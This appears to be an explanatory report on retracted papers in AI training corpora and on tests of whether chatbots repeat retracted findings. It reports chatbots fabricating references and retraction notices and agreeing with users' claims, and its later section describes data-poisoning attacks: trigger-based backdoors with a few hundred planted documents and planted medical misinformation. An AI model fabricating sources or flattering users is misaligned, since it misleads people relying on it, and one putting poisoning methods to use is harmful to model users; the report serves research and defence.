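|---|---:|
| Errors or unreliable results | 27% |
| Paper mill or manipulated peer review | 22% |
| Duplicated or manipulated images | 17% |
| Plagiarism | 11% |
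| Duplicate publication | 10% |
| Falsified or fabricated data | 7% |

A paper can be retracted for several reasons, so the rows overlap. Plagiarism and duplicate publication together account for at most 21% of the matches. The findings of many of those papers may be sound, so it would be wrong to describe peS2o as containing 12,229 false papers.

The 7% for falsified or fabricated data is surely too low as an estimate of fraud, because a notice about manipulated images or "unreliable results" may also describe invented data. The 22% for paper mills is probably out of date, because all these retractions came before December 2022 and the number of paper-mill retractions surged in 2023. A new audit with current retractions would probably find a higher share.

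### How reliable the count is

Gracia wrote down the method and pass marks before running the search, and used a timestamp in the Bitcoin blockchain to prove it. Gracia also reports the checks that failed, one of which directly concerns the retraction count. In a first sample, the matching was correct in 25 of 30 cases (83%). Gracia kept the same matching rule and drew a new sample of 150, in which the matching was correct in 96.7% of cases.

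If Gracia judged both samples by the same standard, chance would produce a gap this large only about once in 80 tries, so the standard may have shifted between them. Pooling the two samples gives a precision of 94.4% and a count of about 11,900, while the first sample alone would give about 10,500. The count is therefore in the right range even on the least favourable reading, but the published interval of 11,694 to 12,470 looks too narrow.

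No person checked the matches. One AI model, Anthropic's Claude, did all the reading and judging in the study, and other sessions of the same model checked its work. A law student reviewed some examples from the part of the study on European Union law, but none of the retraction cases. Two sessions of one model can make the same mistake, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two people. A sample of 150 is small enough for a person to read, and a repeat of the audit should have someone do so.

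Gracia, the study's only author, co-founded Loxyn, which develops the measurement tool used in the study and sells business knowledge software. Loxyn has filed patent applications and could benefit from evidence that training data is full of uncorrected errors. Gracia discloses this and has published the scripts and readings. peS2o and the Retraction Watch Database are also public, so an independent team could repeat the count, though none appears to have done so.

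The figure of 12,229 measures what a model could have read and doesn't show that any model learned these papers' claims. Finding that out would take a separate test. Gracia tested the link between training data and model behaviour only for legal texts, using 1,602 pairs of passages, each with the original wording of an EU law and its official correction. The test compared a model trained on legal documents with the general model it was built from. Gracia had predicted that the legal model would prefer the uncorrected wording at least five percentage points more often, but it preferred that wording slightly less often, in 53.0% of pairs compared with 54.6% for the general model. These were older, smaller models of a different type from today's chatbots, and the result does not rule out an effect for retracted science.

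### Other corpora

peS2o v3 is the obvious next corpus to audit. Gracia counted only v2, although the release of Ai2's *peS2o* that Gracia used also included v3. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), a public corpus of openly licensed text, includes the openly licensed part of v3, with papers up to 6 October 2024. That period includes the wave of retractions in 2023, so an audit could show whether v3 contains more paper-mill papers than v2 or whether its sources had removed them.

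The PDFs in the Olmo 3 mix would be harder to audit. They come from a crawl instead of a catalogue, so an auditor may have to extract each title from the text of the first page, where scanning errors and journal headers make it harder to identify. The developers also removed web addresses from the text, and many papers print their DOI as a web address. Gracia's one in three may not hold for this corpus, because the crawl found papers in a different way.

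Bordignon found repository copies of 7,560 publications, 31% of those searched, which is close to the 32% that Gracia found in peS2o. The agreement may be partly a coincidence, since Bordignon's list includes corrected papers and peS2o includes abstracts of papers that are not open access. Still, it suggests that a corpus built from open repositories will contain a substantial share of all retracted papers unless somebody filters them out.

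Anthropic, Google and OpenAI do not publish the text they train their models on, so outsiders cannot match it against a list of retracted papers. peS2o is not a good stand-in for their data. Publishers now license whole journal archives to AI developers, whose training data can therefore contain the full text of retracted papers that peS2o has only as abstracts or lacks entirely. The share of retracted papers could also be lower than in peS2o if a company filters its data against a list of retractions.

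The companies could run the audit themselves without releasing any training text. A useful report would include the date of the retraction list, the matching rule, the number of papers searched for and found, the results of the hand check and the DOIs of the matched papers. Outsiders could then look for gaps in the list, though they would still have to trust each company's search.

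## Testing whether a model repeats retracted findings

To find out whether a model repeats the claims of retracted papers, someone has to question it, and three questions need separate tests:

- Does the model state the paper's finding as true?
- Does it know of the retraction when someone asks?
- Does it mention the retraction when nobody asks?

For the soy-label paper that ChatGPT recommended, a tester could ask whether soy labels make food taste worse, whether the journal retracted the paper, or what research exists on soy labels and taste. A model can answer one of these questions well and another badly. For example, it might confirm the retraction when asked about it but recommend the paper to everyone who doesn't ask. It might also affirm the finding without having learned it from the retracted paper, since an article from 2000 reported much the same thing.

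### Mentioning a retraction unasked

In September 2024, Thelwall, Lehtisaari and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, to rate the research quality of 217 papers from their titles and abstracts, a judgment that a retraction should affect (*Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?*, 2025). The model had no web search, so it answered from its weights alone. The researchers chose the papers with the most news, Wikipedia and social media coverage from about 56,700 retracted or otherwise doubtful ones. Journals had retracted most of the chosen papers, and the rest had a correction, an expression of concern or only public criticism.

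The researchers ran the request 30 times for each paper. None of the 6,510 reports mentioned a retraction or a relevant error. Some 73% of the papers averaged three stars ("internationally excellent") or more on the scale of the UK's Research Excellence Framework, which runs from one star to four. The model's training cutoff of October 2023 explains very little of this, because only eight of the papers drew their first serious criticism after that date.

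The researchers also accidentally submitted two retraction notices in place of abstracts. These averaged 1.01 and 1.13 stars. The model may have scored them low because they mentioned a retraction, but a notice would score badly anyway because it contains no research. For the 217 papers, the test can't show whether the model's weights held no information about the retractions or the model did not connect that information with the titles and abstracts.

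The researchers searched the reports for warnings using strings such as "retract", "error" and "problematic". Their list did not include "withdrawn", so they could have missed a warning that used only that word. They did read the reports on the 27 lowest-scoring papers, where a warning was most likely, and found only general criticisms and a few remarks about controversial topics.

In *ChatGPT Fails to Flag Retracted and Problematic Articles*, Khedkar quotes Thelwall as saying that the prompt did not ask about retractions "because that's not what a user would do." This makes the test closer to ordinary use, but it does not show whether the model would have reported the retractions if asked.

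### Knowing of a retraction when asked

Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, directly asked three open models, which anyone can download and run without web access, whether papers had been retracted. The test used 161 of the same well-publicised papers, all retracted before October 2023, at least nine months before the models' training cutoffs. OpenAI's GPT OSS 120B identified 29 of the retractions (18%), Google's Gemma 3 27B identified 25 (16%) and DeepSeek R1 70B identified 19 (12%).

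All three models recognised the same 14 papers. If they had guessed independently at these rates, they would have agreed on fewer than one paper on average. The models had clearly learned something relevant, but they may have picked out these papers because the topics are notorious rather than because they had learned of the retractions.

The models' explanations support that suspicion, since the detailed ones were usually wrong. For example, Gemma attributed the retraction of a paper on near-ambient superconductivity to reproducibility problems and fabricated data. The journal's notice cites an inaccurate account of the materials, measurements and data processing, and doubts about the electrical resistance data.

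The wording of the prompt may have lowered the scores. It told the models to answer the question about each article "from its title and abstract", and many negative answers stated that the text gave no sign of a retraction. A model that had learned of the retraction in training could still have given that answer, so the 12% to 18% may understate what the models learned.

Thelwall also asked the models about 34,070 unretracted papers from eight journals published by MDPI. When given titles and abstracts, as in the main test, the models wrongly classified papers as retracted in 28 answers and correctly classified them as not retracted in 48,803, an error rate of about 0.06%. With the full text the rate was 0.11%, even though the same models, when asked, claimed to find clear errors in most of these papers. Both rates count only clear answers, and about half of the full-text runs (nearly 47,000)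 produced no answer or one in the wrong format.

The false alarms could be convincing. In one case, a model wrote a detailed retraction notice for a sound paper, naming the wrong journal and describing overlap with earlier publications that did not exist.

The comparison is also uneven because the retracted papers were among the most widely discussed in science, while the MDPI papers were ordinary journal articles. A model that treats every controversial paper as unreliable would score well on this test but could still be wrong about a controversial paper that is sound.

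Models are probably less likely to recognize that a paper was retracted if few people have discussed it. For 79% of the retracted papers that Gracia checked in peS2o, a model trained only on that corpus could not have learned of the retraction.

### Stating the finding as true

A question that names a paper does not test whether the model will present the paper's claim as true. GPT-4o mini could rate a study highly and still describe its finding as doubtful, or repeat the finding without connecting it to the study.

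Thelwall and colleagues therefore ran a second test that didn't mention any paper. They extracted 61 main findings from the retracted papers, such as "Green coffee extract reduces obesity", leaving out papers retracted only for duplication or ethical breaches. They then asked GPT-4o mini ten times whether each statement was true.

| GPT-4o mini's answer | Number | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| True or probably true | 267 | 43.8% |
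| Consistent with research, or supported by some studies | 58 | 9.5% |
| Partly true, or true in some contexts | 79 | 13.0% |
| Controversial | 29 | 4.8% |
| Uncertain | 38 | 6.2% |
| Not true or not established | 89 | 14.6% |
| Not supported by research | 43 | 7.0% |
| False | 7 | 1.1% |

Of the model's 610 answers, 404 (66%) at least partly agreed with the claim. For 12 of the claims, the answer was "true" in all ten runs. One claim the answers affirmed was that *Acinonyx kurteni* is the earliest known species of cheetah. The only fossil of that species is a forgery, and the journal retracted the paper in 2012.

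GPT-4o mini doubted or rejected five claims every time. Three of them were about COVID-19 and public health, including ivermectin, face masks and vaccination. The researchers suggest that the model either was trained on a lot of text about these topics or had safeguards for them.

The 66% is hard to interpret because the test included no claims from sound papers. GPT-4o mini might also have agreed with 66% of similar sound claims, which would mean it was not distinguishing between the two groups. If it had agreed with 95% of them instead, that would mean its training had already made it much less likely to agree with retracted findings.

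Models also tend to agree with the claims users give them. "They tell us what we want to hear," Jodi Schneider, an information scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, told Khedkar. Testing models on plausible but invented claims would show how much of the 66% comes from this tendency.

A model's agreement with a claim from a retracted paper doesn't show that it learned the claim from that paper, or that the claim is false. The researchers point out that most of the 61 claims are hard to check thoroughly. Sorting the answers into categories was also somewhat subjective, since two people who sorted the same answers agreed only moderately (Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.60).

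Paul and colleagues give one example of OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, an open model, confidently repeating an invalidated scientific claim. One example can't show how often this happens, but the OLMo models suit a larger test because their training data is public. A tester can check whether a paper was in the corpus before asking about its claim.

### Chatbots and research tools that search

Tests of chatbots and research tools that search the web are useful to people who rely on these products, but they don't show what the underlying model learned in training.

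In Yao, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *AI misuse of retracted literature*, the researchers questioned three chatbots about 93 retracted papers on stem cells. They turned each paper's conclusion into a question beginning "Which study concludes that". The article's text and table disagree in places, and these are the table's figures:

| Chatbot | Used the retracted paper | Recognised the retraction | Fabricated a reference |
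|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ChatGPT-4o | 74 | 46 | 5 |
| Grok 3 | 69 | 32 | 15 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1 | 0 | 82 |

Using the retracted paper was acceptable because the question was about exactly that study, but leaving out the retraction was a mistake. Among answers that used a retracted paper, 62% of ChatGPT's and 46% of Grok's included the retraction.

A control test rules out caution as the reason DeepSeek used a retracted paper only once. When Yao and colleagues asked about 20 sound papers from the same journals and years, DeepSeek identified none of them and invented a reference every time. None of the chatbots called a sound paper retracted, but with only 20 papers, the true rate of false alarms could still be above 10%.

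ChatGPT supplied links to the articles for the last ten control questions, so it was probably searching the web. Its 62% therefore can't be taken as a measure of what GPT-4o's weights contain. *Dead Science Walking* (2026), which proposes ways to evaluate AI research systems, cites the study as showing that the three chatbots used 84 of the 93 retracted papers. That figure is the number of papers that at least one chatbot used, including in answers that warned the user.

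In *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature* (2026), Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues combined several tasks into one score. Between June and September 2025, they tested free versions of nine tools on 15 retracted papers: the ten most cited and five of the most recently retracted. For each paper, they asked for an overview of the topic, a list of relevant articles and a summary of the paper, then asked whether the journal had retracted it and why. They asked every question twice.

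| Tool | All five answers correct (of 15 papers) | Retracted paper in overview or list without a warning (of 15) | Rating changed on repetition (of 75 questions) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ChatGPT 5 | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| Claude 3.5 | 7 | 6 | 12 |
| ChatGPT 4 | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 6 | 3 | 12 |
| Perplexity | 5 | 6 | 17 |
| Microsoft Copilot 3.0 | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| SciSpace | 0 | 8 | 7 |
| ScienceOS | 0 | 6 | 8 |
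| Consensus | 0 | 6 | 19 |

The all-or-nothing score makes it hard to see where each tool failed. A tool that handled four tasks perfectly but called the paper "heavily criticized" instead of retracted got no credit for that paper. In the overviews, a tool also got credit for omitting the retracted paper, whether it excluded the paper because of the retraction or failed to find it. Either could explain Copilot's low count of two.

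The researchers asked about retraction status only for retracted papers, so a tool that always answered yes would have done well on that question. The final question, about the reason for the retraction, also reveals that the paper was retracted. Labenbacher and colleagues later added a control group of sound papers, but they did so only for the overview and the list of articles, and they used newer versions of the tools.

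None of the three tools built for research, SciSpace, ScienceOS and Consensus, gave a fully correct set of answers. MIT Technology Review's *AI models are using material from retracted scientific papers* (2025) reports similarly poor results for research tools in June 2025. The magazine asked questions based on 21 retracted papers on medical imaging. Consensus cited 18 of the papers, Ai2 ScholarQA 17, Perplexity 11 and Elicit 5, and none of the tools mentioned a retraction. Consensus cited only five in August, after its developer added retraction data.

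The 21 papers came from a study in which Gu and colleagues questioned ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o. According to MIT Technology Review, its answers referred to retracted papers in five cases and advised caution in only three. Labenbacher and colleagues describe the same study as finding unacknowledged retracted papers in more than 70% of prompts, which does not match five cases out of 21.

Testing a tool on a single famous paper can make it look better than it is. Tay's *How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works? (II)* describes a trial of eight search-based tools on a well-publicised retracted paper about mentoring in science. Several tools, including Ai2 ScholarQA, flagged the retraction. Public discussion of the paper probably made its retraction easier to find. In the magazine's test, however, Ai2 ScholarQA gave no warning for any of the 17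 medical imaging papers it cited, and its developer said it did not automatically detect retractions.

### False alarms about one author

Konradin Metze of the State University of Campinas in Brazil and colleagues asked 21 chatbots to identify the retracted papers in a list of 132 references, according to Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study*. The list included 50 retracted papers by Joachim Boldt, the German researcher who tops Retraction Watch's ranking by number of retractions. It also included 50 of his unretracted papers and 32 papers by other researchers named J. Boldt.

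On average, the chatbots identified fewer than half of the retracted papers. They also wrongly flagged almost 18% of Boldt's other papers and about 4.5% of the namesakes' papers. The difference suggests that the chatbots judged papers partly by their author's reputation. If a chatbot found 24 of the 50 retracted papers and wrongly flagged 9 of the 50 others, more than a quarter of its warnings about Boldt's work would be false.

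Thelwall's much lower rate of 0.06% came from different models, prompts and papers, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. But a test that draws all its control papers from authors with no connection to misconduct would miss this kind of error. The 18% rate may overstate the harm from false alarms, because Boldt's remaining papers are not necessarily sound, but the answers about whether a journal has retracted those papers are still wrong.

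Metze and colleagues first ran the test in April 2025. In July, they questioned seven of the chatbots again, using the original prompt and a shorter one. Some answers now described papers as "worth double-checking" or "high-risk papers to verify" instead of classifying them. Metze considers such hedging useless in practice.

### Which models researchers have tested

Most of these tests used models from 2024 or 2025, and only one asked about the claims themselves.

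| Test | Models or tools | When tested | Finding true? | Retraction known when asked? | Retraction mentioned unasked? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thelwall and colleagues | GPT-4o mini | September 2024 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Gu and colleagues | GPT-4o | By May 2025 | No | No | Yes |
| Yao and colleagues | GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Grok 3 | 2025 | No | No | Yes |
| Metze and colleagues | 21 chatbots | April and July 2025 | No | Yes | No |
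| MIT Technology Review | Elicit, Ai2 ScholarQA, Perplexity, Consensus | June and August 2025 | No | No | Yes |
| Labenbacher and colleagues | Nine chatbots and research tools | June to September 2025 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Thelwall | GPT OSS 120B, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek R1 70B | By April 2026 | No | Yes | No |

The most important question for training data is whether a model states retracted findings as true. The only systematic evidence comes from one small model tested on 61 claims, and newer models may do better or worse.

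No one seems to have systematically tested a model from the second half of 2026. McIntosh and Agrawal questioned ChatGPT in October 2026, but their two examples show only that it can still recommend retracted papers without a warning, not how often it does.

HoangHa's public dataset *retraction* contains raw answers collected in February and March 2026 from OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.5 and other models. Most runs concern whether a paper is retracted. The dataset covers both retracted and non-retracted papers, with web search on and off, and includes 4,775 answers from GPT-5.2 without search. The documentation reports no results, so someone would still have to analyse the answers.

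### How to design a better test

The retracted papers used in the test should have unreliable findings, and their retractions should predate the model's training cutoff by at least several months. *Retractions Revisited* demonstrates one way to select such papers in bulk. It used two AI models to sort 16,663 retraction notices into fraud, not fraud and unclear, and a third to settle the 297 disagreements. This identified 1,540 papers retracted for fraud. The test should also include papers with serious honest errors, which that scheme counts as "not fraud".

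The same researchers paired each fraudulent paper with a randomly chosen unretracted paper from the same journal and year. In 98% of the pairs, the topic matched too. For a test of language models, the papers in each pair should also have similar citation counts and press coverage, since a model probably learns more about famous papers.

Two extra groups of papers would help to detect guessing. Unretracted papers by authors with other retractions would show whether the model relies on the authors' reputations. Papers retracted after the training cutoff, tested with search off, would show how often the model labels a paper retracted when it could not have learned of the retraction. Neither group should supply the sound claims, because their findings may be unreliable.

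The tester writes one short claim for each paper, in the same style for both papers in a pair, and asks the model about it. A specialist who doesn't know which paper was retracted checks whether other studies support each claim. If other studies support a retracted paper's claim, the model may be right to affirm it, so the main result should leave that claim out.

Each claim should also appear in reverse, for example "Green coffee extract does not reduce obesity." A model that agrees with both versions is probably agreeing with the user and tells the tester little about what it learned. The main measure is then

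gap = share of sound claims affirmed − share of retracted claims affirmed.

A gap near zero means the model affirms retracted findings as readily as sound ones. If the gap is large and positive, the model distinguishes between them, even if it can't name any retractions.

**Asking about the retraction.** The tester first asks for an overview of research on the topic, to see whether the model mentions the retraction unasked. The tester then asks directly whether the journal has retracted the paper, using a separate conversation because the direct question can influence later answers. The wording should let the model use what it learned in training and not confine it to the abstract. A few prompts should include the retraction notice, to distinguish a model that ignores the notice from one that never learned of the retraction.

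The tester runs every question with search off and again with search on, and saves the pages that the search returns. If none of those pages mentions the retraction, the search failed. If a page mentions the retraction but the answer doesn't, the model failed to use that information. HoangHa's dataset already records whether the retrieved pages contain a sign of retraction.

Suppose that the search finds a notice for 70% of papers and the model then passes on the warning 80% of the time. For the other 30% of papers, the model gives a warning from its weights 15% of the time. The overall rate of warnings is

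0.70 × 0.80 + 0.30 × 0.15 = 0.605,

or about 61%. Even a model that passed on every notice would only raise this to about 75%, so the developer would also have to improve the search.

**Repeating the questions.** Answers vary from run to run, so a single answer per question is not enough. In Thelwall and colleagues' test, the model called 38 of the 61 claims true at least once, and for five of these it also answered at least once that the claim was untrue or unsupported. But repeated answers about one claim resemble each other, so 610 answers provide much less information than 610 separate claims would. A standard approximation for the effective sample size is

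effective sample = n × m ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ),

where n is the number of claims, m is the number of runs per claim and ρ is the correlation between runs of the same claim. With 61 claims, ten runs and an illustrative correlation of 0.8, the 610 answers are worth about 74 independent ones.

Adding papers usually improves the test more than adding runs. If the model affirms about two-thirds of the claims, a test with 60 pairs measures the gap only to within about 17 percentage points. With 400 pairs, the margin falls to about 7 points.

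**Scoring the answers.** For answers with citations, *Dead Science Walking* proposes the score

R = 1 − U ÷ max(1, C),

where U is the number of retracted works that the answer cites as support without a warning, and C is the number of all citations that support a claim. Neutral discussion of a retraction does not count against the system. One unflagged retracted paper among 500 supporting citations gives a score of 0.998. *Dead Science Walking* warns that a system citing broadly from the literature may often reach that level simply because retractions are rare. The score is more informative on contested topics, where retracted papers are common.

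The score also misses retracted findings that a model repeats from its weights without citing anything. Such an answer gets a perfect 1, because U is zero. The score can therefore supplement the questions about claims, but can't replace them.

Before the test, the tester should decide how to score answers such as "controversial" or "worth double-checking", and have two people classify a sample. The report should include the exact prompts, model versions, training cutoffs and test dates, and the number of unusable answers for each model. Results for tools that search can become outdated within weeks. For example, Consensus cut its citations of retracted papers from 18 to 5 between June and August 2025.

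## How accidental contamination differs from deliberate data poisoning

Nobody seems to have measured the effect of retracted papers directly, by training two models that are identical except that only one sees the papers. The nearest evidence comes from experiments on data poisoning. Two studies from 2025 found that tiny amounts of planted text were enough to change a model. These results don't show that retracted papers have poisoned models trained on peS2o, even though such papers make up about 0.031% of its documents, a far larger share than either study needed. This is mainly because the planted texts all pushed the model in one direction, while the thousands of retracted papers make unrelated claims.

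| | Data poisoning | Accidental contamination |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | To change how a model behaves | To publish, win promotion or make money, or no bad intent at all |
| Target | A behaviour or topic the attacker chooses | None |
| Amount | As much as the attacker can place | Usually one paper per claim, plus the works that repeat it |
| Placement | Wherever a crawler will collect it, often open websites | Journals and scientific archives |
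| Consistency | Every document teaches the same lesson | Each paper makes its own claims |
| Competing true text | The attacker can pick a target that has none | Anything from none to a large literature |
| Public correction | None until someone discovers the attack | A retraction notice for some papers, often years late |

### A planted trigger

A backdoor is a behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a particular string, called the trigger. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tried to make models write gibberish after a trigger and behave normally otherwise. Each planted document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 of these documents through the training data of models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters.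 They trained 72 models in all.

They measured success by perplexity, which is the exponential of the average penalty −log p per token. Gibberish is hard to predict, so its perplexity is high. An increase of more than 50 after the trigger meant noticeably worse text. With 250 planted documents, the increase exceeded 200 by the end of training at every model size, but the attack failed with 100 documents.

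The 250 poisoned documents contained about 420,000 tokens. That was 0.0035% of the smallest model's training data and 0.00016% of the largest model's, yet the attack worked about equally well on both. The number of documents therefore mattered much more than their share of the corpus. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with a trigger that made a model switch from English to German, and in fine-tuning, a shorter round of training on chosen examples. GPT-3.5 Turbo needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to switch languages at least 80% of the time, whether the dataset contained 1,000 examples or 100,000.

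A likely reason is that ordinary text almost never contains the trigger. Adding billions of tokens of clean text therefore gives the model almost no examples of what should normally follow the trigger, and does little to weaken the effect of the planted documents.

### Planted medical misinformation

In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), Alber, Yang and colleagues planted false claims about real medical subjects, which is closer to the case of retracted papers. They used GPT-3.5 Turbo to write 5,000 fake medical articles for each chosen term and mixed them into the Pile. The fake articles made up 0.5% or 1% of the training tokens for their first poisoned models. They then looked for the smallest amount that still had an effect.

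The lowest effective dose of misinformation was 0.001% of the training tokens, in a model with 4 billion parameters. According to a passage from the study quoted in Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, this was about one million of 100 billion tokens, or 2,000 articles of vaccine misinformation, and it increased harmful content by 4.8%. Kowatek's *It's remarkably easy to inject new medical misinformation into LLMs* reports that more than 7% of the model's answers contained harmful information at this dose. Ten times as much misinformation raised that share to somewhat over 10%, so harm grew much more slowly than the dose.

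The poisoned models also produced more harmful content on medical subjects that the researchers had not targeted, according to TechSpot. If retracted papers have the same effect, a test that covers only the claims in those papers will miss some of the damage.

On standard medical benchmarks, the poisoned models scored as well as the clean ones. This finding probably carries over to retracted papers, because the 1,273 exam questions in a benchmark such as MedQA cover all of medicine, and very few will touch any particular false claim. A developer therefore can't take a good benchmark score as evidence that unsound papers did no harm.

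The study's assumptions about safe sources don't hold for accidental contamination. In their supplement, Alber and colleagues classify the 22 components of the Pile by how easily someone could insert misinformation. They count seven as vulnerable, including the web crawls and GitHub, and the other 15 as stable, including PubMed Central and PubMed abstracts, because experts or editors control what goes in. NYU Langone, where the team works, describes an attack in which someone places false text online just before a scheduled crawl, possibly hidden in a page's code. But paper-mill authors have already got past the editors, and most of the Pile's mentions of the medical terms the team chose come from the two PubMed components. Someone who protects a corpus by trusting PubMed and distrusting the open web will keep most of the retracted biomedical papers.

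### Checking answers against a knowledge graph

Alber and colleagues also proposed a way to catch harmful answers after training, using a knowledge graph that stores facts as links between two concepts, such as a drug and a disease it may treat. GPT-4 breaks an answer into claims of this form. A second model finds the closest matching concepts and relationship in the graph, and the software marks a claim as false if the graph doesn't contain that link. A negative statement such as "Aspirin does not treat hemorrhagic stroke" counts as true because the graph has no link for aspirin as a treatment for hemorrhagic stroke.

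The check caught 91.9% of harmful passages, 80.3% of the passages it flagged were harmful, and its overall accuracy was 78.1%. These figures imply that about 71% of the test passages were harmful, an unusually high share, and that the check flagged more than half of the harmless ones. If only 7% of a model's answers were harmful, about one flag in nine would be correct.

The graph may also contain retracted findings, because software compiled it from PubMed Central and PubMed abstracts. If it does, the check would approve an answer that repeats one of them. A claim about an obscure gene is probably missing from the graph, so the check would flag it whether or not it was true.

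The supplement reports that three simpler measures did not significantly reduce harm: telling the model to follow the best evidence, giving it a relevant PubMed abstract, and fine-tuning it on 16,407 medical questions and answers. But the models had not been trained to follow instructions, so a modern chatbot might respond better to the first two.

### When other text contradicts the claim

The penalty formula from the first section shows why a trigger and a false finding can behave differently. Suppose that a corpus completes a sentence with a false ending f times and with the true ending t times, and that the model gives them probabilities p and 1 − p. The total penalty is

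−f log p − t log(1 − p),

which is smallest when

p = f ÷ (f + t).

When deliberate poisoning uses a trigger phrase, no sound text follows that phrase in the training data. The probability of the poisoned text that best fits the data is therefore 1, however large the corpus becomes. A retracted finding can appear alongside sound text on the same question. If 20 documents state the finding and 80 state the opposite, the best-fitting probability for the finding is 0.2. If the developer doubles the sound text on the subject, it falls to about 0.11. For a contested claim, the probability depends on the false documents' share of the text about that question, not of the whole corpus.

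The formula is a simplification, because a model also takes the context of a statement into account and can learn that a blog and a textbook give different answers. But it helps explain why the two studies lead to different predictions for larger models. Alber and colleagues estimated that an attack on a model trained on 2 trillion tokens would require 40,000 articles, 20 times as many as for 100 billion tokens. Their estimate assumes that the articles have to make up the same share of the training data. If only the number of documents mattered, 2,000 would still be enough. Souly and colleagues didn't test false claims that compete with true ones, so their result doesn't settle which estimate is right.

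Competing text does not give complete protection. Kowatek reports that the 60 medical topics Alber and colleagues considered averaged more than 200,000 mentions each in the corpus. Even so, 2,000 articles on vaccines had a measurable effect.

A retraction notice adds little text that contradicts the retracted finding. It usually states that readers should not rely on the paper, and seldom that the opposite of the finding is true. A notice withdrawing a study of green coffee and obesity therefore does little to make a model more likely to write "green coffee does not reduce obesity". Later studies that report the opposite result increase that likelihood much more.

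A paper-mill claim about an obscure gene may have no competing claims in the training data, because nobody else has studied that gene in that disease. In this respect it is like a trigger, and the formula again gives a best p of 1. However, the formula gives the value p would reach after enough repetition, and a single paper may move the weights only slightly in that direction.

### How much text supports each claim

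The 250 planted documents all trained the same behaviour, so they should be compared with the number of documents that support a single claim, rather than with all 12,229 retracted papers in peS2o.

| Case | Documents | Competing text |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger, attack failed | 100 | Practically none |
| Trigger, attack succeeded | 250 | Practically none |
| Vaccine misinformation | 2,000, spread over many claims | A very large amount |
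| TIGIT paper | 1, plus up to 529 citing works | Other research on TIGIT |
| Soy-label paper | 1, plus up to 94 citing works | Unknown |

The TIGIT paper could be in the same range as the successful attack, but the soy-label paper falls below even the failed one. Most retracted papers probably do too, since the median paper in Gracia's sample had only one late citation.

These counts are upper limits, since some of the citing works won't be in any given corpus and others mention the paper without repeating its finding. Those that do repeat it often use only a sentence. If each of the 529 citing works spent 40 tokens on the TIGIT paper's claim, the total would be about 21,000 tokens, or 5% of the 420,000 in the trigger experiment. However, most of the planted tokens were random characters that could only teach a model to produce gibberish, so a model may learn more per token from a clear sentence.

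We shouldn't treat 250 as a threshold for false claims in general. In the fine-tuning experiments by Souly and colleagues, the number of examples needed for 80% success rose from 20 to 90 when they reduced the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. The number for a false scientific finding could be higher or lower than 250, and presumably differs between findings.

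### Repetition and varied wording

A model is more likely to learn a fact that appears in many documents. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023) counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject of a question and its answer. Models answered correctly more often when there were more such documents. They also retrained a model without some of these documents, and it did worse on the corresponding questions.

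Varied wording also matters. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) trained models on biographies of invented people and then taught them to answer questions about half of those people. When the corpus contained only one version of each biography, the models could reproduce the text but answered almost no questions about the other half. When it contained several versions with different wording and sentence order, the models answered most of these questions. Rewording the biographies of only some people also improved answers about the rest.

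Models gradually lose facts that do not recur in their training data. Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, inserted passages about invented facts into the training data. Each exposure raised the probability the model assigned to those facts, but the gain faded as training continued on other text. It faded faster when the passages were exact duplicates than when they were paraphrases.

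These findings suggest that a heavily cited retracted paper is a much greater risk than one that nobody cites. Hundreds of authors restate its result in their own words over many years, so the result appears in the training data many times and in varied wording. An attacker has to create that repetition and variety deliberately, as Alber and colleagues did with 5,000 articles per term. Extra copies of the same PDF probably add less risk than the same number of independent citations.

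A model trained on an uncited paper-mill paper may be able to continue its text but not answer a question from it. The templates that mills use could still have an effect across many papers. If hundreds of papers claim that various genes drive various cancers, each claim may appear only a few times, but the general pattern appears hundreds of times. A model might then become too ready to agree that any given gene drives a cancer. Nobody seems to have tested this. A good test would be to use the paired claims described in the previous section, with genes for which sound studies found no effect.

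### What survives later training

Further training before release can weaken what a model learned from the corpus. Souly and colleagues found that training on clean text slowly reduced how often the language-switching attack succeeded. They also simulated the training that teaches a model good behaviour, using German questions with English answers. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 such examples cut the attack's success rate to below 30%, and for a smaller open model the rate fell almost to zero.

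That result is less reassuring for retracted findings. Answering in the wrong language is one general behavior, so a few correct examples can fix it everywhere. Retracted findings have no such behavior in common, so teaching a model that green coffee doesn't cause weight loss barely changes its answer about a gene or a fossil. Training a model to be more cautious about scientific claims might help, but it would also make the model more hesitant about sound ones.

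### Bixonimania

Bixonimania is an eyelid condition that Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented with her team in 2024 to see whether chatbots would repeat it. The team attributed it to blue light from screens and wrote about it in two blog posts, the first published on 16 March 2024, and two preprints, dated 26 April and 6 May. The clues that it was a hoax were obvious. One preprint stated that "this entire paper is made up", according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, and the acknowledgements thanked colleagues on the Starship Enterprise.

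In April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini attributed it to too much blue light. The chatbots gave some answers in response to questions that named the disease, and others in response to questions about discoloured eyelids and blue light.

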